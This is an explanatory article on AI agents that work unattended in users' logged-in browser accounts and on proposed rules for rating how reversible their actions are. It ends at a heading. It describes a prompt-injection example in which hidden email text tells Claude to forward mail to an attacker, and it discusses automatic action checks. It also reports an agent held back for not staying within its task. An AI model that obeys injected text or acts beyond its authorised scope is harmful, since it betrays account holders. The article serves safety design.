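# AI agents that work unattended in logged-in browser accounts, and the reversibility rules proposed for them

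## How an AI agent operates a logged-in account

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen or page and then clicking and typing, usually in a web browser. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an early one, Operator, in January 2025. By October 2026, Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had their own agents, and several of these agents keep working in a person's email, shops and business tools after the person closes the laptop. Such an agent can send, buy or delete something against the account holder's wishes while nobody is there to stop it. Whether the account holder can repair the damage depends partly on how the agent gets into the account and what the website lets it do there.

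### The loop

All of these products run on a simple loop, which OpenAI describes in its guide for developers. The developer's application sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions, which the application carries out in a real browser. The application then sends back a screenshot of the result, and the model uses it to choose the next actions. The loop ends when the model returns no more actions. The available actions are roughly those a person can perform with a mouse and keyboard, plus waiting and taking a new screenshot. In the guide's example, the task is to open a page's filter panel and search for the word "penguin". At one point the model returns a left click 405 pixels across and 157 down the screen, followed by typing the word.

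The model only writes requests, and a separate program carries them out on the website. The browser and its login are on the program's side, and OpenAI warns programmers that resuming a conversation with the model does not restore the browser session or the login. Likewise, rewinding the conversation to an earlier point does not undo anything the agent has since done in the account.

For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short script that can combine many clicks with loops and conditions. In its guide, OpenAI suggests taking a new screenshot after each short group of actions, so the model can make several clicks before it sees the page again.

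An agent that reads pages from screenshots can get exact text wrong. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the product, describes a test in which the agent had to find a virus's genome in a public archive and report its first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten tries but got the letters wrong every time. When asked to copy a long key or a Bitcoin address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them as a person would. Results from a January 2025 model are a poor guide to how well a late-2026 model reads, and an agent that writes scripts can extract the text directly from the page. Still, this kind of error matters because the agent can be on the right page and get a digit wrong, and nothing about the page looks wrong afterwards.

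### What a logged-in session gives away

Each request that a browser sends to a website is separate, so the site needs a way to link it to an account. When a user signs in, the site gives the browser a token, usually a small piece of text called a cookie, which the browser attaches to every request that follows. During this logged-in session, the website treats every request from that browser as coming from the account holder, without asking for the password again. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie alone is enough to get into the account, without the password or the second factor.

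When an agent clicks in a logged-in browser, the browser sends the same request, with the same cookie, as it would if the user had clicked. The request contains no record of who decided to send it.

Websites do sometimes recognise an automated browser. OpenAI's help article *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that some sites block its agent even when the same page opens normally in the user's own browser, and it points site operators to instructions for letting the agent in. Amazon blocked Meta's agent from its shop soon after launch, citing privacy and security risks, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. In such cases the site detects a kind of browser, which it can admit or block. Once it has admitted the browser, it can't tell the clicks the user wanted from the ones the agent got wrong. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells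 users that they remain responsible for every message, purchase and change that Claude makes in their browser.

### Three ways of joining an agent to an account

Claude in Chrome, an extension that Anthropic piloted in 2025 and has since opened to all paying subscribers, lets Claude work in the user's own browser. Claude "shares your browser's login state", according to the documentation for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so it can reach any site where the user has an open session without a new sign-in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents this as the selling point, because many internal dashboards and vendor portals offer Claude no other way in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the company's own Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile and cookies. An agent working this way can reach every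 account the user has left logged in, which for most people is a large number. Anthropic advises giving Claude a separate browser profile with no access to bank, health or government accounts.

Operator had its own browser, in which the user signed in to particular sites. OpenAI folded it into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) is now marked as outdated, but the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's current product for longer tasks, uses the same arrangement. This browser runs on a remote computer and has its own cookies, so it starts with no access to anybody's accounts. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses while the user types the username, password and any security code into a form, then continues in the logged-in session. Notebookcheck dates the sign-in feature to 25 August 2026 and notes that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out signing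 in only shortly before. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears that site's data in the ChatGPT settings. Choosing accounts one at a time is clearly better than handing over a whole browser, but users have to remember which accounts are still open on a machine they rarely see.

Anthropic also has a hybrid in the desktop version of Claude Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. The app contains a browser separate from the user's own, and the user can copy existing logins into it by importing cookies. The launch announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, said the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites (where one login opens many services) unless the user chose to include them. The help article, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, instead says that every site starts selected, with banking, email and sign-in providers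 labelled at the top of the list. The user has to clear the ones that should stay out, so anyone who accepts this default imports their most sensitive logins.

The newest arrangement is the always-on personal agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, that stores the person's data and credentials and keeps working after the person closes the app. OpenAI's Dots also have a cloud computer and browser, and connect to more than 4,000 apps. Claude Duet, which Anthropic is previewing to a waitlist in the United States, checks the user's connected accounts every few hours. These agents differ from a remote browser mostly in that they can start work themselves. In an OpenAI example reported in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill for an article, prepared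 the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved.

Personal agents do much of their work through connectors, which link the agent directly to a service without going through the web page. According to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), Duet uses its browser for sites that have no connector. The difference matters for safety because a connector can have limited permissions. For instance, Meta lets people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it, and OpenAI restricts a Dot to read-only tools when it does research on its own initiative. In a browser session, the agent can do whatever the account holder can do on the site, unless the agent's developer sets a narrower limit.

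| Date | Product | Where the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Remote browser |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), replacing Operator | Remote browser |
| 2025 as a pilot, 2026 on all paid plans | Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | The user's own Chrome |
| August 2026 | Sign-in for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser (OpenAI) | Remote browser |
| September 2026 | Muse (Meta) | Its own cloud computer, always on |
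| September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Its own cloud computer, always on |
| October 2026 | Claude Duet (Anthropic), waitlist only | Its own cloud computer, always on |

### Hidden passwords, open accounts

All three companies now advertise that the model never sees the user's passwords. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* describes one method. Claude requests a login from 1Password, a password manager, which shows the user which login Claude has requested and why, waits for biometric approval, and enters the credentials directly into the page. Muse does something similar with its own credential store. In TechRadar's *I tried Meta's new Muse AI agent*, the reviewer asked Muse to buy a pair of shorts. Muse requested the reviewer's Amazon login, which Meta says went into storage that the main agent cannot read.

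Keeping a password out of the model's conversation protects against its theft. A password in the conversation may end up in a log, or a hostile page may trick the agent into typing it somewhere else. Whoever obtains it can then log in from any machine and try it on other sites.

Hiding the password from an agent does not limit what it can do once it is logged in. The agent can then do what the account holder can do, and sending a message to the wrong person or deleting the wrong folder takes no password. Some sites ask for the password again before certain changes, such as setting a new recovery address. On those sites a hidden password does restrict the agent, at least where the user has to approve each use of it. The agent can also see what is in the account. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and whatever those tabs show, including a bank balance, becomes part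 of the conversation. The session cookie also still gives access to the account without the password. On a help page about Atlas, a browser it has since retired, OpenAI tells people not to share cookie or session files with anyone.

### Where the harm comes from

OpenAI's system card for Operator sorts possible harms by source. The user may ask for something harmful. In the card's example, someone tries to order a regulated chemical to a home address, and Operator refuses. The model may make a harmful mistake, such as emailing the wrong recipient or setting a medicine reminder for the wrong date, both of which happened in OpenAI's tests. A hostile website may also attack the agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and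 one of them contains a hidden line telling Claude to forward the others to an attacker.

The sorting is useful because a safeguard against one source can fail against another. A confirmation, in which the agent shows a proposed action and waits for the user's approval, can catch a wrong recipient or a hijacked agent. It cannot stop a user who wants the harm, since that user will approve. The sources overlap, though, because a hostile page succeeds only if the model mistakenly obeys it, and the card itself introduces prompt injection as a category of model mistake. The card also describes the model's own contribution as honest error, which by autumn 2026 looked too narrow because an agent can understand its task and still go beyond it. That September, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within ...", according to a safety executive quoted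 in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

When an agent misreads something, the error can carry into its later actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with an electrician's invoice that shows both this month's charge and the total for the year so far. The agent finds the message in the inbox, mistakes the total for the amount due, and pays it on the electrician's website. The next screenshot shows a successful payment, which is what the agent set out to achieve, so nothing in the loop prompts it to stop. It then tells the electrician, in the user's name, that the larger sum is on its way. Finally, it archives the message, which removes the invoice from the inbox, where the user might have compared the two figures.

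After the reading error in the second step, the agent carries out every later step correctly based on what it read. If each of the five steps had a 98% chance of success, independently of the others, about 90% of runs would be free of error. But that figure doesn't reflect how serious each error is. An archiving error can be undone with a click, while the reading error has already led to a wrong payment and a false message. In OpenAI's tests of Operator, small text-editing errors also compounded, and the agent sometimes spent its remaining time trying to fix them. Those failures were visible, but the invoice run ends with a report of success. The risk of such false reports is presumably why OpenAI's guide tells programmers to check the actual outcome in the application instead of relying on the model's final answer.

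### What "unattended" means

OpenAI built Operator assuming that the user would be nearby. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator used watch mode, which stopped the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. In an unattended run, by contrast, the agent carries out a task while no one is watching or ready to answer.

A run is unattended only if nobody is watching it and nobody can answer when the agent pauses for confirmation. Someone who starts a task in ChatGPT Work and goes out with their phone on is not watching, but can still answer. If the phone is off or the person is asleep, the run is unattended, even though the same product would pause at the same point.

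Whether an agent works unattended depends on what happens when it would otherwise have asked somebody, not on where its browser runs. Claude in Chrome works in a window that the user could look at, but users can schedule tasks for it daily, weekly, monthly or annually, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains. A Dot runs in a remote data centre, but its owner can open its screen at any time and follow along. When either agent reaches a point where it would have asked, it can wait, which stalls the task until the user returns. Or the decision can pass to an automatic action check, a separate program or model that reviews each proposed action in place of the user. This is the default in the Claude in Chrome side panel. Anthropic also offers a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude does not pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically.

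## Which actions on a website can be undone

One proposal for unattended runs is to let the agent act without asking whenever somebody could undo the action afterwards. That only works if people can tell in advance which actions can be undone, which is hard on websites. A button labelled "Delete" or "Cancel" often reverses only part of what happened. For example, deleting a sent message usually removes the sender's copy but not the recipient's.

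### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put back a recorded earlier state, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify the user |
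| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to a state the user accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost known beforehand | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class includes changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone |

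Looking up an old order has no effect. Renaming a private folder is restorable, and booking a hotel room with a fixed cancellation fee is compensable. Removing a colleague from a shared workspace counts as hard to recover from (R3), even if the button for inviting them back is on the same page, because Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in that class as a matter of policy. Emailing a customer list to a stranger is irreversible. An agent may still take an irreversible action, such as sending a particular letter, if the user has explicitly authorised it.

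An action is rated on what it does if it works as requested. If it has several effects, the most serious one determines the rating, so when saving a form both updates a private note and emails a supplier, the rating is based on the email. An action that the system does not recognise counts as irreversible. The rating also depends on who is acting, because an administrator may be able to restore a deleted page while an ordinary member would have to ask for help.

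An action on a website can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full earlier state. The actor must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Websites often meet some of these requirements and fail others. A shop may keep a record of the old delivery address after an agent changes it, but the customer can't restore it on an order that has already shipped. A user can restore the old text of a public profile in seconds, but other people may already have read the new text.

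Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the message. They treat automatic notices differently. If moving a calendar entry triggers an email to the guests, they rate the move by whether the entry can go back to its old time. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification might rate such actions as less reversible. The stricter reading seems safer for an unattended run, because the guests may rearrange their day hours before the user finds out.

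"Restorable" was the hardest label to justify. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, meaning named operations that an agent can call, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 31 reviewed tools that the draft labelled restorable, only one kept its label, while 15 moved to compensable, ten to hard to recover and five to irreversible. Of the 34 labelled irreversible, 30 kept their label. The review was not an independent check, because a coauthor did it from AI suggestions, and the paper doesn't present it as one. The changes mostly made the ratings more cautious, partly because the draft and the review made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

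### Compensation

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes together or not at all, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. While a transaction is in progress, the database can cancel it by restoring the old values from a log. Once it finishes, other transactions may read the new values and act on them, so databases conventionally treat it as permanent.

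*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes how to correct a finished transaction that turns out to be a mistake by running a compensating transaction, a new transaction that offsets the old one and leaves other people's later work in place. In the paper's example, a customer returns a purchase, and the shop gives a refund or store credit, depending on its policy. The shop also has to decide whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list.

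Another of their examples shows how a compensated action can leave traces. A flight has 95 of its 100 seats reserved. One customer reserves the last five, so the system refuses a second customer who asks for three. When the first customer cancels, the number of reserved seats returns to 95. But if the first booking had never happened, the second customer would have three seats and the count would be 98.

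Korth and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition. Let S be the database's starting state. Let X be the history containing the mistaken transaction, its compensation and everything that others did in response. Let Y be a history containing only what the others would have done on their own. The compensation is "sound" if X(S) = Y(S), meaning that both histories lead from S to the same final state. Cancelling the flight booking is not sound by this definition, although they regard the result as acceptable.

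If nobody has read the changed data in the meantime, compensation in this model is the same as ordinary undo. This is close to Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that no outsider has seen the change. Compensation can also be sound after others have acted, as long as their operations and the compensating ones give the same result in either order. If one person adds two to a total by mistake, another adds five and the first then subtracts two, the total is what it would have been without the mistake. The airline example fails this test because the system's refusal depended on how many seats were taken at that moment.

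Korth and colleagues exclude "real" actions that no later transaction can reverse, such as dispensing money or firing a missile. Many tasks people want a browser agent to do, such as paying and sending, are at least close to irreversible in this way.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply compensation to AI agents using the saga, a pattern they credit to the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga splits a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect separately, and pairs each step with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. For example, if an agent has booked a hotel and then a train, and the flight reservation fails, the system cancels the train and then the hotel. SagaLLM also records the dependencies between steps so that it can work out what a failure affects.

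A saga needs a working compensation for every step, but nothing can compensate for sending an email full of private data. It also depends on knowing whether each step happened, and if the browser times out after the agent clicks "Pay", the agent may not know whether the payment went through. The most serious difficulty for unattended runs is that a saga starts compensating only when a step fails. In the electrician example, the agent paid the wrong amount but the payment succeeded, so no failure would have triggered compensation.

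### Where the definitions disagree

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides agents' actions into three classes in TaskVM, a prototype that lets people supervise agents working across several applications. A "reversible" action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, is one that ordinary clicks can completely undo. A "compensatable" action has lasting external effects that another action can offset. An "irreversible" action, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a payment, permanently changes an external system.

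The two schemes differ most over messages and payments. Yang and colleagues count a mistaken notification as compensatable, because the sender can follow it with a cancellation message. Waghmare and Sufi treat content that has reached an outsider as irreversible, whatever the sender does next. Yang and colleagues treat a finished payment as irreversible, but under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria it could be compensable if the payer knows how to get a refund and what it will cost. Waghmare and Sufi warn, though, that a refund button alone is not enough to show that all the consequences are limited.

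Whether a follow-up can repair the damage from a mistaken message depends on the content. A correction repairs most of the damage if an agent announces the wrong meeting time, but none of it if the agent sends out a salary list. A rule based on content would be more accurate than treating every message to an outsider as irreversible, but the software would have to judge the content correctly. The cruder rule is much easier to apply.

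When a user asks to go back, TaskVM uses its classes to preview which completed steps it can restore and to mark the effects it cannot offset automatically. It never shows a finished payment as undone.

### Two kinds of checkpoint

Developers use "checkpoint" for two things. A human checkpoint is a fixed point in a task where the agent must wait for a person's review before continuing. A saved-state checkpoint is a stored copy of the agent's or an application's state, from which work can resume. A human checkpoint before a payment can prevent it, but a saved-state checkpoint helps only afterwards, and only with the data in the copy.

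Resuming after an approval is easy to confuse with resuming after a crash because the same software often handles both. An agent may have to wait hours for an approval, so the program saves its state, stops, and resumes when the answer arrives. It also resumes from saved state after a crash. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines both cases in software frameworks for building agents.

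Rolling an agent back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, does not recall an email it has sent. As Yang and colleagues write, "a checkpoint is not time travel". Suppose a program saves an agent's state at nine o'clock, the agent emails a client at five past, and someone then restores the nine o'clock copy. The client still has the email, but the agent has no record of sending it and may send another.

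*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, argues that outside commitments must stay traceable to the records that authorised them. Rolling back an agent's memory can remove the record while the commitment stands. The survey finds that the 435 works it covers focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

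### Paying twice

Repeating an action after a rollback can cost money. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and attaches a unique reference number to the request. The agent crashes after the bank has made the transfer, and its framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. With no memory of paying, the agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a separate transfer and the recipient gets $1,000 in total.

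Banks and payment services guard against repeated requests by ignoring any request that carries the same reference as an earlier one. This works when a conventional program resends an identical request. But when an AI agent is restored to an earlier state, its language model writes the request afresh and may give it a different reference. Small numerical differences can change the wording even on settings meant to remove randomness. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated bank, and it paid twice in every trial with a restore. They also point out that a dishonest payee who can make the agent crash has a reason to do so.

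A browser agent faces a similar problem even though it doesn't write reference numbers itself. If it repeats a shop's checkout after a restore, the shop may well create a second order with a different number, and both orders will look genuine.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a log of completed effects that survives the rollback. When a restored agent makes a new request, a small language model compares it with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps. If the request has the same purpose as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without contacting the bank again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the system blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues had demonstrated the duplicate payment but not yet built this defence, and they note that the model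 could misjudge a request.

If the program logs a payment only after it succeeds, a crash between the click and the log entry leaves no record, and the agent pays again. A safer program logs what it is about to do before the click and the outcome afterwards. If it resumes and finds a planned payment with no recorded outcome, it can check the account's payment history before trying again. Khan's formal rules count a payment as made even if the confirmation never reached the agent, and allow it at most once however often the task stops and resumes.

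According to their documentation, the frameworks treat finished work differently when an agent resumes. CrewAI continues without repeating it, and LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and reuses them. LlamaIndex Workflows reruns the current step from its beginning when a person's answer arrives, so its documentation advises developers to make the part before the question safe to repeat. If one step emails the electrician and then asks the user whether to pay, the email can go out again when the user answers. Khan's tests also showed that some frameworks did not behave as their documentation led developers to expect.

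An approval for a single action, such as a payment, can also be used more than once. Khan found that when several processes resumed from the same approval at once, each could carry out the approved action. Zheng and colleagues describe a related fault in which a rollback restores a single-use approval that the agent has already used. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it again, so the service needs its own record of the approvals it has acted on.

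### The invoice, step by step

In the electrician example, the agent pays the yearly total instead of the amount due. Its five steps fall into Waghmare and Sufi's classes roughly as follows.

| Step | Usual class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the email | R0, no effect | R1 if opening it marks it as read |
| Read the amount | R0, no effect | Nothing |
| Pay on the electrician's website | R3, hard to recover, because a refund needs the electrician's agreement | R2 if the site guarantees refunds at a known cost; R4 if the money cannot come back |
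| Message the electrician | R4, irreversible | R1 while the message is still a private draft |
| Archive the email | R1, restorable | R4 if the mailbox deletes archived mail and nobody retrieves it in time |

A payment involves two actions that belong in different reversibility classes. Typing an amount into a form usually leaves nothing to undo, but pressing "Pay" can be hard to reverse. An agent that groups several clicks together may fill in the amount and submit it before checking the page again.

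Some mail services hold a message briefly before sending it so the user can stop it. In an unattended run nobody is there to stop it, so the delay should not lower the rating unless another program checks the message during that time. The same goes for refund periods that expire before the user returns.

Whether an action counts as reversible can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Once the agent has read data during a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. A one-line note to an electrician might look harmless on its own, but if the agent has already searched the whole inbox, the note could contain something from another email.

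Repairing the run in reverse order, as a saga would, works reasonably well here. The user moves the email back to the inbox, which recovers the invoice with both figures. The user can then write to the electrician to correct the earlier message and ask for the difference or a credit on the next bill. This works only if the user notices the error. The agent's first mistake was misreading the amount, and no reversibility class would make it pause at that step, because reading an amount changes nothing.

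### Reversibility and severity

Basing an agent's autonomy on reversibility is attractive because nobody has to predict how bad a mistake would be. If the user can put everything back, a mistake should waste only a little time. Waghmare and Sufi, however, say that reversibility cannot replace judgements about severity or authorisation, and that a compensable action can still cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

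An action can cause harm that remains after the action is undone. Suppose an agent archives a letter from the tax office with a Friday deadline, and the user finds it on Monday. The mailbox has kept the full letter, the user can move it back without help, and no outsider has seen that it moved. All three requirements for exact restoration hold, but the deadline has passed. The requirements cover who saw the change and who can reverse it, but not what the user would have done if the change had never happened.

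Archiving the tax letter could be classed as irreversible from the start, because the missed deadline is one of its consequences and Waghmare and Sufi apply their classes to consequences as well as to the visible record. To rate it that way beforehand, though, the agent would have to know what the letter said, when the deadline fell and when the user would next look, which already amounts to assessing severity.

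A simple formula shows what reversibility leaves out. Let p be the chance that an action is a mistake, h the harm it does per hour while it stands, t the hours until somebody notices, and c the cost of putting it right. The expected loss is then p × (h × t + c). A restorable action has a small c. Its h can be large, as when an agent takes a shop's product page offline over a busy weekend, and in an unattended run t may last until morning or longer. (The formula assumes steady harm, whereas a missed deadline does all its damage at one moment.)

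A rule based on reversibility can also be too strict. A thank-you note to a client is irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's definition, so their suggested policy would stop an agent from sending one unless the user had authorised it. The agent saves little effort if the user has to approve every polite reply.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several rules by replaying recorded agent runs and counting where each rule would have paused for approval. The runs included 29 harmful actions that they could trace to attacks. A rule that paused only for high-severity actions would have stopped nine of them, with 1,087 pauses across 1,209 ordinary runs. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have stopped 18, with 1,895 pauses. Their own rule, which combines the classes with the check on data the agent has read, would have stopped all 29, with 1,904 pauses. The 11 it caught beyond the read/write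 rule all depended on treating the fetching of a web page as a possible data leak. The runs came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers chose which attacks to count, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

In these runs, the classes led to no fewer questions than the read/write rule. That is unsurprising if few actions are restorable, and even before the review, only 31 of the 203 tools in the draft list that change anything were labeled restorable. The severity rule led to far fewer questions but missed most of the attacks. For unattended work, a sensible rule would probably let an agent act alone only when the action is restorable and would do little harm if left in place until the user came back.

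### Agents that judge reversibility themselves

Waghmare and Sufi assign each tool a reversibility class in advance, in a list. This suits connectors, where "send email" is a separate, named operation. But a browser agent mostly clicks, and a click can open a menu or transfer money depending on what is under the pointer. No list can cover every button on the web. Waghmare and Sufi found that even closing a browser tab may or may not lose a draft, depending on the browser and the page.

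Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, have worked on a similar problem for years. Waghmare and Sufi cite two examples. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent to reset its surroundings, which helped it avoid situations it could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues used a measure called "relative reachability" to penalise agents for cutting off states they could otherwise have reached. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

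*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines estimates of reversibility with rollback. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the agent receives a penalty and returns to the previous state. In CliffWalking, a simple grid game with a cliff along one edge, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%. A program can restore such a game's previous state exactly, and no outsider is watching, but websites rarely meet either condition.

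Hartmann and Carbune propose something similar for agents that operate a computer screen in *Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (September 2025), published on Technical Disclosure Commons, a public archive for descriptions of inventions. Before each action, the agent reasons about what to do next and predicts whether the action could be undone. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it first criticises or refines its plan. The system stores the effects of its actions as training examples, and training penalises an inaccurate irreversible action more heavily than an inaccurate reversible one.

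In this proposal, reversibility determines how carefully the agent thinks, whereas in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme it determines when a person must approve an action. The agent can therefore run unattended, but nobody is there to catch a wrong prediction. Mistaking a reversible action for an irreversible one only makes the agent think longer than necessary, but after the opposite mistake it takes an irreversible action straight away. A cautious version would treat every uncertain case as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do with unrecognised actions.

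The screen often does not show enough to predict whether an action can be undone. After an agent archives an email, the inbox looks the same whether the mailbox keeps archived mail forever or deletes it after a month. Training an agent on the observed effects of its actions would not help much if it sees only the next screenshot.

In the invoice task, the agent should at least predict that the payment is irreversible and stop to check its plan. But if it reviews only its notes, which record the yearly total as the amount due, it will confirm the mistake. To catch the error, it would have to reopen the invoice and compare the amount due with the figure in its notes.

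## What developers' published rules require

An agent often cannot tell from the screen whether it could undo an action, so its developer has to decide beforehand which actions need a person's approval. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of these decisions in safety reports, help pages, terms of use and advice to users. The kind of document matters because a company may build one rule into its software and leave another to the user's judgment.

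### Operator's rules

OpenAI set the pattern with Operator in January 2025. Its staff separately rated tasks, such as buying a pair of shoes, and the actions within them, such as searching a shop or completing the checkout. The ratings depended on how much harm each could cause the user or anyone else, and how easily someone could reverse it. Completing the purchase needed a safeguard because the agent might order the wrong pair, which OpenAI expected to be frustrating rather than dangerous.

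When OpenAI counted the mistakes of an early version, it treated a mistake as easy to reverse if someone could fix it within a few minutes. This loose definition covers only the effort needed to fix a mistake, whereas Waghmare and Sufi also ask whether an outsider has seen the change.

Operator's three main safeguards were confirmations, refusals and watch mode. It asked for confirmation before finishing an action with an effect outside the conversation, such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In one published example, the user tells Operator to delete every email under a certain Gmail label. Operator selects the emails and then asks whether to go ahead, so the user can check the selection on the screen before anything is deleted.

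OpenAI judged some tasks too risky even with user confirmation and trained Operator to refuse them. These tasks included bank transactions, buying or selling stocks, and high-stakes decisions.

On sites where a mistake could do more damage, watch mode paused Operator when the user left. The user could resume the task when they returned.

Confirmations and watch mode can fail in different ways. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation, so the user is asked only if the model identifies the action as one that needs it. Watch mode depends on the user's behaviour, so the model presumably can't skip it by misjudging an action. But it can only establish that a user is present, and someone who has the page open while talking on the phone may satisfy the rule without noticing what the agent does.

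Six months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a successor with the same safeguards. Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive site, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. That makes sense because the agent still has what it read in the inbox when it visits the next site. OpenAI also disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that a hostile page could not extract facts from earlier conversations. The agent was supposed to refuse to gamble, buy regulated goods or transfer money between accounts.

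OpenAI tested confirmations separately for a group of critical actions, including completing a payment, sending a high-stakes message and changing who has access to a document. The owner can reverse an access change in seconds, but a stranger may have read the document by then, which is a good reason for the agent to ask first.

### Approval modes in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic leaves more of the choice to the user. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which users select from a menu next to the message box.

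In "Manually approve" mode, Claude first writes a plan naming the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out alone, but checks with the user before departing from it, visiting another site or taking a sensitive action such as downloading a file. Anthropic's one-line summary, that Claude asks before each action, sounds stricter than this. Because the user approves the plan before Claude has opened the pages, the plan cannot include details Claude learns only from those pages. For example, a user might approve "reply to the electrician about the invoice" without approving any particular figure.

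In "Automatically approve" mode, an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Before each action, Claude checks for problems such as prompt injection or an attempt to send private data elsewhere. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking about every step, so an unattended run then has to wait for someone to answer. Anthropic had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past the check, but it still advises users to "stay close" when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

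Anthropic recommends "Skip all approvals", the mode with no approval questions or automatic checks, only for users who completely trust everything involved in the task, including the apps and files. Browser tasks rarely meet that condition, since other people control most web pages.

Users can also grant permission site by site, either for a single action or with "Always allow actions on this site". The second option is broad for a mailbox, where archiving a newsletter and writing to a client both count as actions on the same site. Even with it selected, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, such as giving one service access to an account on another.

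Some rules hold in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. Other actions are off limits whatever the user has allowed:

- making purchases or other financial transactions, and trading investments
- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- deleting anything permanently, including emails and the contents of the trash
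- downloading files from untrusted sources, and modifying system files
- giving investment or financial advice
- carrying out instructions that come from emails or web content

These lists only partly follow reversibility. The ban on permanent deletion fits, because Claude can still archive an email or move a file to the trash, where the user can recover it. But the lists also cover purchases and new accounts, even though a customer can often return a purchase and usually close an account. An email to an outsider is much harder to take back, yet neither list includes sending one. In "Automatically approve" mode, the safety check decides whether it goes out. Anthropic may have been as concerned with fraud and liability as with undoing mistakes.

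The ban on following instructions from web content is harder to enforce with software than the other bans. A program can recognise a checkout page and block it, but it cannot easily tell whether Claude is filling in a box because the user wants it filled or because hidden text on the page told Claude to. Users also ask Claude to follow instructions on a page, such as a council's directions for renewing a parking permit. The ban therefore describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Claude can obey it only when it recognises where an instruction came from.

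Claude is supposed to need explicit permission to grant an authorisation in every mode, but in "Skip all approvals" mode it does not pause to ask. Both can be true if Anthropic has trained Claude to make an exception and ask before these actions. But no automatic check runs in this mode, so Claude's own judgement would be the main safeguard against its mistakes.

### Scheduled work in Cowork

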